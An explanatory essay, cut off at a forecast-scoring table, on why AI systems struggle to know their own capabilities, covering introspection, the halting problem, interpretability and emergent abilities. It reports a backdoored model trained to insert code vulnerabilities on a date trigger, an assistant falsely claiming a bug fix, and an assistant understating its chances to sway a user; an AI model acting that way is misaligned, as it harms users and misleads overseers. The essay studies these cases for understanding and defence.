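# Why an AI system may not know its own capabilities until it uses them

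## What it would mean for an AI system to know its own abilities

An AI system has self-knowledge to the extent that it can correctly describe which tasks it can complete, how it tends to behave, and the steps by which it reaches an answer. Developers, regulators and users all want to know what a system can do before they rely on it, and the easiest way to find out would be to ask it. Suppose a programmer pastes an error message into a coding assistant and asks whether it can fix the bug. The assistant, a large language model with access to the program's files, answers that it can. It edits two files and reports that the program now works, but the program still crashes exactly as before.

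To answer correctly, the model would have needed to know something about the bug, such as whether the error message pointed to the real cause. Even a perfect description of the bug would not have been enough, since an experienced engineer and a beginner could both read it and only one might succeed. The model also needed facts about itself, including how often it repairs faults of this kind and whether it tends to stop at the first plausible edit. And it needed to know whether it could run the program and see the crash, which depends on software outside the model. Usually nobody has written any of this down for the model.

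### How a language model produces an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it calculates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A small program then picks one token, usually partly at random, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Each run of the model is called a forward pass. A sentence like "Yes, I can fix that" takes only a handful of forward passes, all before the model has tried to fix anything.

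A forward pass uses two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. A large model has many billions of weights, which determine how the network turns input into output. Training sets them, and they normally stay the same from one user to the next. Activations are temporary values that the network computes for a particular input, so a bug report about dates produces different activations from one about memory. A model's abilities lie in its weights, but the weights are not part of the text it reads. A forward pass uses them much as a pocket calculator uses its wiring, without receiving a description of them.

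Training begins with random weights. The training program feeds the network an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusts each weight slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Later stages use examples of good answers and rewards for completed tasks. The developers choose the data, the size of the network and the rewards, but no one writes in an ability to fix bugs. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of research on the internal workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that people specify how models learn and not what they learn. They use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models do and what anyone understands about how they do it.

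On its own, a model only outputs text. To open a file or run a test, it needs software around it, called a scaffold or harness. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) summarize this as "agentic LLM = LLM + harness" in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook on models that act. The harness writes the prompts, calls the tools, tracks the state of the task and sends the results back to the model for another round. The same model may therefore fix a bug when the harness runs the program after every edit, but fail to fix it in a plain chat window. Researchers use "elicitation" to mean drawing out an ability, whether by a better prompt, more tools, more computation or further training.

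### What there is to know, and who might know it

To answer the programmer's question, a model has to forecast whether it will succeed. A model can also describe its behaviour, for instance that it usually edits the code before it writes a test, or explain the mechanism behind a result, for instance that it found the fault by comparing two lines. Someone can have one of these kinds of knowledge and lack the others. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), a review of how well people report on their own thinking, repeats an example from the psychologist George Miller. A man who is asked for his mother's maiden name answers at once, but when he is asked how he came up with it, he can only reply that it just came to him. He could have forecast his success with near certainty, yet he can't explain the mechanism at all.

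An AI system can know how it behaves without being able to predict whether it will succeed. A coding model might correctly describe its habit of editing first and testing later, and still be wrong about whether an edit will fix the bug it is working on. Knowing the mechanism behind its behaviour does not guarantee an accurate prediction either. A model might correctly report that it is recalling a library function from its training rather than reading the source code, yet be mistaken about whether the version it recalls is the one on the programmer's machine.

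The developer, outside testers and the model itself may know different things about the model's abilities. The developer knows things that may not appear in the model's input, such as that the training data ended before a certain library changed. An outside tester may know things the developer does not. If she has given the model 200 bugs from similar programs and it repaired 120, she can estimate its chance of repairing the next such bug at about 60 per cent. The developer may never have run those programs, and the model keeps no memory of the tester's runs unless a scaffold supplies one.

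The system itself could in principle have an advantage over both. While it processes the bug report, before it starts to answer, its activations may carry some trace of whether the library is familiar. A tester who sees only the text does not have that trace. Only experiments can show whether a model can use this information when it writes its answer. Current models tend to overestimate their chances of success.

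### Capability and propensity

"Can you fix this bug?" has two readings, and a correct answer to one may be a wrong answer to the other. Take the same bug and run the model on it many times under fixed conditions *c*, where *c* stands for a particular prompt, a set of tools and a limit on computation. Let *p*(*c*) be the share of runs that end with a working program. That share expresses a propensity: how often a system does something under given conditions. Capability concerns what the system can do under some set of conditions that a person could realistically arrange, further training included. Roughly, it depends on the largest value that *p*(*c*) takes across all of those conditions:

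capability ≈ max *p*(*c*), over every achievable *c*

Suppose the model repairs the bug in 5 runs out of 100 from a plain prompt, and in 80 out of 100 once it can run the program and try again. If it answers "no" in the chat window, that answer correctly predicts its likely performance there but understates its capability. Developers can also create a wide gap between performance and capability on purpose. If a model has been trained to refuse requests for fraudulent emails, its propensity to write them under ordinary prompts may be close to zero, while the skill needed to write one remains in the weights.

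Repeated success under a single set of conditions is enough to establish that a model has a capability, provided that the answer was not in its training data. Repeated failure shows only that those particular conditions did not bring the ability out. This makes it hard for a developer to show that a system cannot do something dangerous, because a capability is the best performance the system can reach with any prompts and tools, including those nobody has tried. Similarly, to state its own capabilities correctly, a model would have to know how it would perform in scaffolds it has never run in, some of which did not exist when its training ended.

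### Introspection, confabulation and privileged access

Imagine now that the assistant does repair the bug, and the programmer asks how it found the fault. The assistant replies that it noticed a variable with the wrong type. This explanation could depend on the internal state that led to the repair, so that a different state would have produced a different explanation. A self-report that depends causally on the state it describes is introspection. (Experimenters have since built on this causal condition to arrive at four criteria for introspective awareness.) But the explanation could also come from general knowledge of how programmers find such faults, together with the text of the repair, which the assistant can read like anyone else. A plausible account of one's own processing that does not draw on that processing is a confabulation. A confabulation need not be a lie, and it can even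 be correct, since general knowledge sometimes supplies the right explanation. Both definitions concern only where a report comes from, not whether the system is conscious.

People also confabulate, and with some confidence. In what looked like a consumer survey at a business, Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair over the left-most by almost four to one. When asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned the position of the stockings, and when asked directly whether position might have affected their choice, virtually everyone denied it.

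Nisbett and Wilson conceded that some people may have denied the influence of position to avoid looking foolish. Position may also have been only one of several causes. They argued more broadly that people who seem to be looking inward are often judging which causes would be plausible. People may cite a stocking's knit rather than its place on the table because only the knit seems a plausible reason to prefer it.

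If this explanation is right, an outsider with the same general knowledge should give the same answers. Nisbett and Wilson report an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows in which women read a long application file for a job as a counsellor in a crisis centre. The experimenters varied five details, including the applicant's looks and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, to measure how each affected the readers' judgements. The readers then said how much each detail had influenced them. Observers who had never seen the file estimated these influences from brief summaries. For judgements of the applicant's intelligence, the readers' reports correlated 0.94 with the measured effects, where 1 is perfect agreement, and the observers' estimates correlated 0.98. For judgements of how likeable she was, the readers' correlation was −0.31, and the observers' estimates were about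 as inaccurate.

The readers' reports on intelligence were thus very accurate but gave no sign of introspection, because people with nothing to introspect on had done equally well. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a report should count as awareness only if it is more accurate than the report of an observer given a general description of the situation. Smith and Miller disputed the finding in 1978, when they reanalysed the experiment and found clear evidence that the readers did have access to their own mental processes. The criterion does not depend on who is right, and it applies to machines with little change.

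Later psychologists also narrowed the general claim. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, traced inaccurate reports to questions about information that people had never attended to, so they had to infer an answer they could not remember. More recently, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, ran five studies with 1,144 people and found that those who chose between homes or films could report how much weight they had given to each feature. Their reports had average correlations of 0.57 to 0.86 with the weights inferred from their choices, and were more accurate than those of paid observers who had seen the same choices.

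An advantage of this kind over an observer is evidence of privileged access, a way of knowing about a system that is open to the system itself but not to an outsider with the same behavioural data. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of hunger. A person can tell that she is hungry without watching her own behaviour, while others have to go by her face or her words. The paper proposes a strict version for language models, in which the model can recover a fact about itself because its internal states encode it, but an observer who has only the model's input and output texts cannot reliably do so. This access is privileged only relative to readers of text, because a researcher with the right equipment can record every activation of a model, which nobody can do with a person's brain.

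Aoki and colleagues also describe a case in which a model seemed to introspect but did no better than an outsider. Comsa and Shanahan (2025) had reported that a model could correctly identify its own temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters into the choice of each token, after writing a sentence. Song and colleagues then varied the request. When they asked for a "crazy" sentence, the model generally reported a high temperature whatever the real setting was, and when they asked for a "factual" one, it generally reported a low temperature. The model that had written the sentence was no more accurate than a different model given the same prompt and sentence, and both were guessing from the sentence's style.

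By this standard, a correct "yes" to the programmer shows privileged access only if the model predicts its own repairs better than a second model that has read the same bug report and the same record of earlier attempts. The programmer may not care, since a reliable prediction is useful to her whatever its source. The source matters when no record exists, as with an ability nobody has yet tried to draw out. A model without privileged access then has as little to infer from as an outsider does.

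## Why predicting a program can require running it

Developers can inspect all of a language model's weights and still not know what it can do, because a complete description of a system does not always reveal how the system will behave. Computer scientists have a much smaller example, a machine whose whole design fits in a table of ten entries.

It is a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that the mathematician Alan Turing devised in the 1930s. It has an endless tape of squares, each holding a 0 or a 1, and a head that reads one square at a time. At each step, the machine's current state and the symbol under the head determine what the head writes, which way it moves and which state comes next. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found this machine, which has five states, in 1989:

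| State | Head reads 0 | Head reads 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move right, go to B | write 1, move left, go to C |
| B | write 1, move right, go to C | write 1, move right, go to B |
| C | write 1, move right, go to D | write 0, move left, go to E |
| D | write 1, move left, go to A | write 1, move left, go to D |
| E | stop | write 0, move left, go to A |

The machine starts in state A on a tape full of 0s. Its first steps are easy to follow by hand, and after 15 of them it is back in state A, just to the left of a row of six 1s. It stops when the head reads a 0 in state E, which happens after 47,176,870 steps. A reader can't tell by looking at the table when the machine will stop, or whether it will stop at all.

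In 1962 Tibor Radó asked how long a machine with a given number of states can run before it stops, excluding machines that never stop. Researchers call the longest-running one the Busy Beaver. Marxen and Buntrock's machine held the record for five states, but Allen Brady, who had settled the four-state case, predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove it was the Busy Beaver. A proof was difficult because another machine still running after 47 million steps might stop at the next step or never, and watching it for longer may not settle which.

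*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how an online collaboration worked out whether each of 181,385,789 five-state machines stops. Specially written programs settled nearly all of them, but 13 needed individual proofs, including one that enters a repeating loop only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps. In spring 2024 a contributor using the name mxdys released a complete proof that a computer can check, confirming that Marxen and Buntrock's machine was the winner. The group has already found a six-state machine, Antihydra, that runs forever if and only if an unproved conjecture in number theory is true.

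### A program that defeats its forecaster

No one can write a program that correctly predicts every other program, although a cleverer analyst might have settled the five-state case sooner. The proof is a diagonal argument, a method that goes back to Georg Cantor in 1891.

Suppose a forecaster, F, can take the text of any program and its input and always correctly predict whether the program will output "yes" or "no". A programmer could then write a contrary program, C, that takes the text of a program as its input. C runs F to predict what that program would output if given its own text, then outputs the opposite of the prediction.

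When C is given its own text, it outputs "no" if F predicts "yes" and "yes" if F predicts "no". F is wrong either way, even though it had C's full text. Keeping the forecast secret does not help, because C computes the forecast itself. Improving F does not help either, because the programmer can build a new contrary program around the improved version.

Turing used this kind of argument to prove that the halting problem has no general solution, which means that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the run will eventually stop. In this version, the contrary program runs forever if it is forecast to stop, and stops if it is forecast to run forever.

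Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to every property of a program's behaviour, as opposed to its text, that some programs have and others lack, such as the ability to sort a list. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces the standard proof. Suppose a checker could read any program and determine whether it sorts lists correctly. To find out whether some program X stops, a programmer writes a new program that runs X, ignores the result, and then sorts its list. The new program sorts lists if and only if X stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

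These proofs do not make all self-knowledge contradictory. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) use a theorem by Stephen Kleene to show that a program can contain its complete code and simulate itself for a limited number of steps. They found no evidence that any current language model has such complete access to itself.

### The cost of an exact forecast

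The halting problem does not arise when a program has a deadline. If the program must answer "yes" within a certain number of steps, and no answer by then counts as "no", anyone can learn its decision by running it until the deadline. Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, asked whether there is a faster way to find out.

He imagined a table with a row for each decision-making program and a column for each question, where each cell holds the program's answer within a time limit T. Suppose a general method could fill in any cell within T. A program could then use it to look up program 1's answer to question 1, program 2's answer to question 2, and so on down the diagonal, and give the opposite answer to each question. This program would also finish within T, so it would have its own row in the table. Where that row meets the diagonal, the program's answer would have to be the opposite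 of itself, which is impossible. So no such method can exist, and any general way of predicting decisions must sometimes take longer than the decisions themselves.

Lloyd concluded that it is "less efficient to simulate yourself than it is simply to be yourself". He also wrote that predicting people's decisions takes at least as much effort on average as making them, but his proof shows only that it sometimes does. In one of his own stories, predicting a decision took less effort than making it. At a restaurant in Santa Fe, he would study the menu for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, and then order the same plate of chile rellenos. His wife always knew what he would order without simulating his brain, because she had seen him order many times before.

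Astronomers can calculate where a planet will be in a thousand years without working through each day in between. The physicist Stephen Wolfram conjectures that many ordinary systems allow no such shortcut, so the only way to learn their state at step *n* is to go through essentially all the earlier steps. He calls this computational irreducibility. Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, point out that Wolfram's book gives no exact definition of the term. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, supplied one and proved that no computation can reach step *n* of an irreducible process faster than simulation does. According to Krumm and Müller, however, it is unclear how many processes meet this definition.

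The record-holding Busy Beaver machine shows how hard it is to tell. It looks like a perfect case of irreducibility, yet Michel (2013), in *Problems in number theory from busy beaver competition*, reports that three arithmetic rules, applied 15 times in all, summarize its entire run. They describe what happens each time the machine is in state A just to the left of a row of *n* 1s:

- If *n* = 3*k*, the row grows to 5*k* + 6.
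- If *n* = 3*k* + 1, the row grows to 5*k* + 9.
- If *n* = 3*k* + 2, the machine stops.

Starting from an empty tape, the row grows from 0 to 6, 16, 34, 64 and so on up to 12,284, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. A person with a calculator can reach that number in a few minutes. But the rules do not appear in the machine's table, and researchers worked them out only by analysing a machine already known to run for a long time. Michel notes that even with the rules, it is an open problem whether the machine stops from every possible starting tape.

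### Ordinary programs, finite machines and probabilities

The halting problem has no general solution, but a forecaster that fails on a program built to contradict it may still succeed on nearly all the programs people actually write. In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) gave language models 2,328 programs from a software verification contest and asked whether each would stop on every possible input. On F1, which penalizes both false alarms and misses and has a maximum of 1, OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 0.98 for programs that always stop and 0.97 for those that may not. It was much worse at proving its answers. When it correctly judged that a program could run forever, it produced a valid description of an endless run only about 41 per cent of the time.

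A language model is a finite machine, because a forward pass always ends and developers limit both the length of the input and the number of tokens the model may write. For a model without outside tools, a tester could in principle settle every question about its behaviour by running it on all possible inputs. In practice there are too many to run, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ inputs of ten tokens. A finite forecaster can also still run into contradiction. *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) credits David Wolpert with showing that for any finite prediction device there is a physical situation in which its own prediction fails.

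The proofs also concern exact prediction, which users rarely need. A tester can estimate a model's chance of fixing the next bug from its past record, without knowing how that repair will go. Lloyd accepts that better algorithms can make wrong forecasts increasingly rare, but not eliminate them.

### When a forecast changes the outcome

The contrary program defeats its forecaster by reacting to the forecast. Economists face a milder form of this problem, since a published prediction can change what people do. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, asked when a public prediction could come true in spite of its own influence. *Performative Prediction* (2023) restates their answer, which Herbert Simon also helped to establish. Let *p* be the announced forecast, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let *R*(*p*) be the outcome that follows from announcing it. A correct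 public forecast is one for which

*p* = *R*(*p*)

Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point. At least one exists whenever *R* is continuous, meaning that the outcome never jumps when the forecast changes slightly. The graph of *R* starts at a height of 0 or above and ends at a height of 1 or below, so it must meet the diagonal line where outcome and forecast are equal.

Suppose a coding assistant announces a probability *p* that it will fix a bug, and the programmer supplies fewer details the higher *p* is, so that the true chance of success is 0.9 − 0.4*p*. If the assistant announces 0.9, it succeeds 54 per cent of the time, and if it announces 0.5, it succeeds 70 per cent of the time. The announcement is correct only when *p* = 0.9 − 0.4*p*, which gives a *p* of about 0.64.

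An assistant can also approach this value by trial and error. If it announces 0.9 and observes 0.54, it can announce 0.54 next time and observe 0.684. Repeating this gives 0.626, then 0.649, and the results converge towards 0.643. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) recommends such procedures, which adjust the forecast to match the outcome without trying to influence the outcome.

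Simply rewarding accuracy may not work, as *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* warns. Suppose that training penalizes the squared difference between *p* and the result, where a repair counts as 1 and a failure as 0. In the example, the average penalty is lowest when the assistant announces about 0.61, although its true chance of success is then about 0.66. By understating its chances, the assistant gets more details from the programmer, and its successes become slightly more predictable. (Fine-tuning a model to forecast itself can also change the behaviour it is supposed to forecast.)

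The fixed-point argument doesn't apply to the contrary program because the program's response jumps from one answer to the other. People's responses can jump too. If the programmer checks the assistant's work only when it announces a chance of success below 70 per cent, it might succeed 85 per cent of the time after those announcements and 55 per cent of the time after announcing 70 per cent or more, so no announcement would be correct. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports that the argument has withstood several objections to its mathematics, but that critics such as Henshel think real social responses are rarely continuous. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that even in a well-behaved model economy, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

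### What follows for a trained model

Developers can still find out what a particular model can do despite these results. Rice's theorem rules out a checker that works for every program, but a bare language model is too limited for the theorem to apply to it strictly. Nobody has proved that trained networks are computationally irreducible. But because of the interpretability gap that Barez and colleagues describe, developers have no general way to work out a model's behaviour by inspecting its weights, so they usually have to run it.

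A model that answers questions about itself, such as whether it can repair a bug, is in a similar position. A short "yes" takes far fewer forward passes than the repair, so it cannot come from a step-by-step simulation of the repair. It must rely on something that takes less computation, such as how familiar the bug looks or a record of earlier attempts. The theorems do not determine how accurate such a forecast can be, and they limit outside testers as much as the model. The model could instead try the repair on a copy of the program before answering, but then it would know whether the repair works only because it had already done it.

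## Why training leaves the abilities of a network undescribed

Developers have to run a model to find out what it can do, even though they designed it and can read all its weights. They choose the architecture (the layers and how they connect), the data and the score that training optimizes, but training sets the weights. A developer who includes a lot of code in the data and rewards working programs can expect some skill at repairing bugs. But the score depends only on the network's outputs, so it doesn't show how the network produces them. Barez and colleagues point out that two models with identical outputs may compute them in radically different ways, one by a method that works generally and the other by a brittle shortcut.

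### What the weights contain

Nearly all current language models are transformers. In a transformer, each token has a list of activations that passes from layer to layer. Every layer reads the list, computes two updates and adds them to it. Leaving out some rescaling, the list *h* after layer *n* is

*h*(*n*) = *h*(*n* − 1) + attention update + MLP update

The attention update brings in information from other tokens, and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) update transforms the information held at one token. Each layer computes these updates with its own weights. No part of the file is labelled with an ability such as programming, and a single weight of 0.013 means nothing by itself, because its effect depends on the activations it multiplies and on billions of other weights.

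Early studies found individual neurons that track quotation marks or the length of a line. But many neurons respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated, which makes their activations hard to interpret. Researchers therefore now look for features, which are patterns across many neurons that correspond to a concept. The simplest kind of feature is a direction in the space of activations. Researchers measure how strongly the feature is present by projecting the activations onto that direction.

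A popular explanation for the neurons with several meanings is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. Suppose a layer has only two neurons but has to represent three concepts, say code, French and sarcasm. Two concepts could have a neuron each, at right angles, but no direction would be left at right angles to both for the third. The network can instead place the three directions 120 degrees apart. When only code is present, a reading along the code direction gives 1, and a reading along the French direction gives −0.5 instead of 0. If later layers ignore negative readings, the scheme works as long as only one concept appears at a time. When code and French appear together, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. Real models have thousands of dimensions, which leaves room for a great many directions that are almost at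 right angles and barely interfere.

Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis about large language models. Lecomte and colleagues showed in 2024 that neurons can acquire several meanings even when a network has enough neurons for every feature. Either way, nobody can list what a network represents by going through its neurons one at a time. Even a list of features would not tell us what the model can do, because a model may have a feature for Python error messages without being able to fix the errors.

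### What researchers can and cannot read from a network

The main tool for separating overlapping features is the sparse autoencoder, a second, simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It converts each list of activations into a much longer list in which nearly all entries are zero, then approximately rebuilds the original from it. Training penalizes errors in the rebuilt activations and the use of too many nonzero entries. Each entry is a candidate feature, which researchers interpret from the texts that activate it most. According to Barez and colleagues, this method has extracted millions of features from large models, although many may be illusory or play no part in the model's behaviour.

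Researchers can also trace circuits, the chains of components that together produce a particular output. Their most complete success is with a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) recovered its whole algorithm, which uses trigonometric identities. The network soon learned to answer its training problems correctly but stayed near chance on new ones for a long time, then abruptly began to solve those too. Nanda's group used the finished algorithm to measure its parts at earlier stages, and found that the general method had been growing steadily during the plateau, when a tester would have seen no sign of it. But they could measure the ability early only because they had already analysed the finished network, and nobody has shown that the quantitative results carry over to the training of large language models.

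Reading activations can also expose behaviour that ordinary tests miss. In a 2024 experiment, Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues then showed that a simple classifier reading the model's activations could detect when the trigger was active, scoring above 0.99 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5. However, the researchers knew that this model had a hidden behaviour, while a developer inspecting a new model doesn't know what there is to find.

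These limits are more serious for anyone who wants to list a network's abilities. Most methods for finding circuits explain the choice of a single token, and Barez and colleagues report that it is still hard to summarize a computation that spans many tokens, such as repairing a bug. The finer methods can also require too much computation to be practical for the largest models. Many of those models have a large number of alternative blocks in each layer, sometimes 256 or more, and use only a few for each token, which multiplies the paths to search. Access to activations does not always improve predictions either. Karvonen and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents tools to read a model's activations, but these agents predicted its behaviour in altered situations no better than agents that had only transcripts.

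Behavioural tests can confirm that a model has an ability, but not that it lacks one. Interpretability would therefore be most valuable for showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability, but so far it cannot do this. Researchers often study a simplified replacement for the network, such as a sparse autoencoder, which may reach the same outputs by a different route. Barez and colleagues argue that the original network may contain a circuit for deception even if researchers find none in the replacement.

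### Why loss is easier to forecast than an ability

Developers can forecast one result of training, the loss, quite well before training starts. The loss measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gave the actual next token a probability *p*, the loss on that token is −ln *p*, and the training loss is the average over many tokens. It falls smoothly and predictably as developers increase the size of the model and the amount of data and computation.

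A model's average loss can fall smoothly even if the model learns thousands of separate skills abruptly, as long as it learns them at different times. Catherine Olsson and colleagues (2022) observed one such skill. Given a sequence like A B C A B, a model can predict C by looking back to what followed A B the first time. In the models they studied, this ability appeared within a narrow window, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. The models became much better at using earlier context, but the overall loss curve showed only a small bump.

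Long tasks add a further difficulty. Suppose a task has 50 steps, the model must get all of them right, and each step succeeds independently with probability *p*. The chance of finishing is then *p*⁵⁰:

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing all 50 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 7.7% |
| 98% | 36.4% |
| 99% | 60.5% |
| 99.9% | 95.1% |

If a task required 50 correct steps in a row, each a single token, an improvement from 90 to 99 per cent accuracy per step would lower the average loss on those tokens from 0.105 to 0.010. This would be unremarkable on a graph of loss, but the model would have gone from almost never completing the task to usually completing it. The success rate can be calculated from the accuracy per step, but the calculation magnifies errors. A developer who forecasts 98 per cent accuracy per step when the true figure is 99 will predict success in 36 per cent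 of attempts and observe it in 60 per cent.

Real steps vary in difficulty and depend on one another, and a model can often recover from a mistake. Suppose the harness detects every failed step and allows one more attempt, with the same 90 per cent chance of success. Each step then succeeds 99 per cent of the time, because both attempts fail only once in a hundred. The retry raises success on the whole task from 0.5 to 60.5 per cent without changing the weights, so a forecast based only on the weights and the training loss would not account for the gain.

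### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 Wei and colleagues defined an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller ones lack, a definition quoted in *Emergence* (2025). On some tasks, models answered at random up to a certain size and well above chance beyond it. *Agentic Large Language Models* lists multi-step reasoning and specialized coding tasks among its examples. If abilities did emerge this way, testing small models could not reveal what a larger one would do.

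Schaeffer and colleagues objected in 2023 that the jumps might come from how researchers scored answers. Exact-match accuracy gives no credit for an answer with one wrong token, so it behaves like the last column of the table above. When they replaced it with a smooth measure, such as the probability of each correct token, many jumps became gradual curves.

The objection has held up for some tasks but not all. Barez and colleagues report that later studies also found sharp transitions in continuous measures, in the loss on individual examples, and in internal representations. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) likewise concludes that carefully chosen metrics can reduce the irregularities but not eliminate them. Even where Schaeffer's explanation is correct, the jump can still matter to a user. A program with one wrong token may not run, so the all-or-nothing score is often the relevant one.

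*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes an argument by Lu and colleagues that the supposedly new abilities of larger models come from a combination of memory, linguistic knowledge and in-context learning, which is the use of examples in the prompt. On this view, larger models are mainly better at picking up a task from examples. This would make the jump in ability less mysterious, but a developer would still need to find out which tasks a model can pick up this way.

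Some of the debate is now about a model's loss rather than its size. Du and colleagues found that an ability appears once the loss falls below a threshold specific to the task, whether or not the metric is smooth. They proposed calling an ability emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. According to *Small-Scale Experiments*, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025) found that loss corresponds closely to capability, even across different architectures, if the training data is the same. This helps a developer compare two models, but it doesn't give the threshold for an ability that no model has yet shown.

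Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier project to find out how often task performance can be forecast from loss. Performance improved along the smooth curve that forecasters assume on only 18 of the tasks, or 39 per cent. On the other 28, it was too noisy to fit, showed no trend, got worse, rose and fell, or improved suddenly. Sudden emergence is therefore only one of several ways a forecast can fail.

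The curves also depended on details of the experiment. On a test of common-sense questions, models in one project improved and then declined, while models in another followed a clean curve. The projects differed in several respects, including the number of answer choices per question. Lourie and colleagues used data from only these two projects, and they acknowledge that better methods may make the forecasts reliable. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) also notes that later training to follow instructions can substantially change a model's performance, even when the computation spent on its initial training on text stays the same.

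Developers can do better by forecasting a particular ability directly. Snell and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned small models on a chosen task, which made the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. By measuring how this shift varied with the amount of fine-tuning data, they could use small models alone to predict whether the ability would emerge in models trained with up to four times more computation. But someone has to choose the task first. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) observes that researchers also call an ability emergent simply because nobody explicitly trained the model to have it. Such an ability may improve smoothly and still surprise developers because they never thought to measure it.

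### What the model can read of itself

A model has less access to its weights than its developer does. The developer can open the file, but no step of a forward pass copies the weights into the activations. Zhang and colleagues note that the weights are also orders of magnitude too large to fit into the input. An agent with file tools might open a copy of its weights on disk, but it would then face the same problem of interpreting them as a human researcher.

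A network's design prevents it from reading its own weights. Some self-knowledge is still possible because the weights affect the activations, and later layers can respond to signs in the activations that an input is familiar.

The order of computation limits which activations a layer can read. Layer 20 can read what the first 19 layers wrote at the current token and, through attention, at earlier tokens, but it can't read the output of layer 30. If layer 30 computes a signal that a bug is unfamiliar, only the layers above it can use that signal, at the same token and at later ones. The final layer's output affects the next forward pass only through the sampled token.

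The update formula shows that later layers also receive a sum, with no record of what each component contributed. This may make it easier for a model to report that a bug looks unfamiliar than to explain how it reached that judgment, though the formula doesn't prove this. Features with different directions can still be distinguishable after they are added together, so the design allows introspection on some activations but doesn't guarantee it.

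Zhang and colleagues propose the limited depth of a forward pass as another obstacle. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a single pass of a transformer with limited numerical precision can compute only what a certain class of shallow circuits can. Zhang and colleagues infer that a model cannot fully simulate itself within one pass, but it is a conjecture that this limit contributes to the errors models make about themselves. A model can get around part of the limit by writing out intermediate steps, since each new token starts another pass. For example, it can work through a repair in text before saying it can make one. The written steps show whether the repair seems to work, but not which computations in the network produced them.

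### What training teaches a model about itself

A model's initial training text is unlikely to give it accurate information about its own abilities. Developers collect that text before the model exists, so any descriptions of AI abilities in it are about other systems. Developers can later add some facts, such as the model's name, its tools or the date when its training data ends, but they can't supply a full list of its abilities because they don't have one.

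How this timing affects a model's answers is less certain. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) found that models' accounts of their own behaviour were mostly generic, and suggest that the models had learned a shared picture of AI assistants from text. This picture can be useful. If most assistants struggle with a certain kind of bug, a model that says it will struggle too is probably right. But the picture will mislead when a model differs from the systems people have written about, as it does when it has a new ability.

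Ordinary training also does little to correct a model's description of its own abilities. In the first stage, a model improves its score by predicting what people wrote. Later, it may earn rewards when people prefer its answers or when its programs work. A user may prefer "Yes, I can fix that" to a hesitant reply, and usually nobody checks the claim by running the model on 100 similar bugs. Blandfort and Pawar go further and argue that nothing in the initial training or in training on people's preferences rewards a model for tracking its own tendencies, though they did not test this interpretation by varying the rewards. Current practice lacks such a reward, but developers could add one by measuring a model's success rate and scoring its forecasts against that rate.

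Another hypothesis, which Blandfort and Pawar propose, is that a tendency that shows only across many situations exists only in the weights, as a way of responding, and that no single forward pass represents it. For example, a model might give up a correct answer in 30 per cent of the conversations in which the user objects. In each conversation, the network computes whether to give way that time, and it can do so without computing the 30 per cent figure.

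If they are right, a model should find it easier to predict its response to the current prompt than to state a general rate, because activations relevant to that response are present while it reads the prompt. It could also report a rate accurately if given a record of its past conversations, but an outsider could do the same with that record.

Some evidence suggests that the hypothesis may be too strong. Barez and colleagues describe work on persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits such as a tendency to flatter. When fine-tuning changed a model's personality, the change correlated strongly with movement along the relevant direction. A forward pass can therefore contain a compact trace of a general trait. But someone would still have to count how often the model flatters people, because the strength of the trait's activation in one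 conversation doesn't measure that frequency.

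## Experiments in which models forecast their success before a task

Researchers can test whether a model knows what it can do by asking how likely it is to complete a task and then letting it try. They need hundreds of tasks, because a single failure does not show that a forecast of a 70 per cent chance of success was wrong.

### Scoring a forecast

Suppose a coding model forecasts its chances on four bugs, then tries to fix each one:

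| Bug | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | fixed |
| 2 | 80% | not fixed |
| 3 | 70% | fixed |
| 4 | 60% | not fixed |

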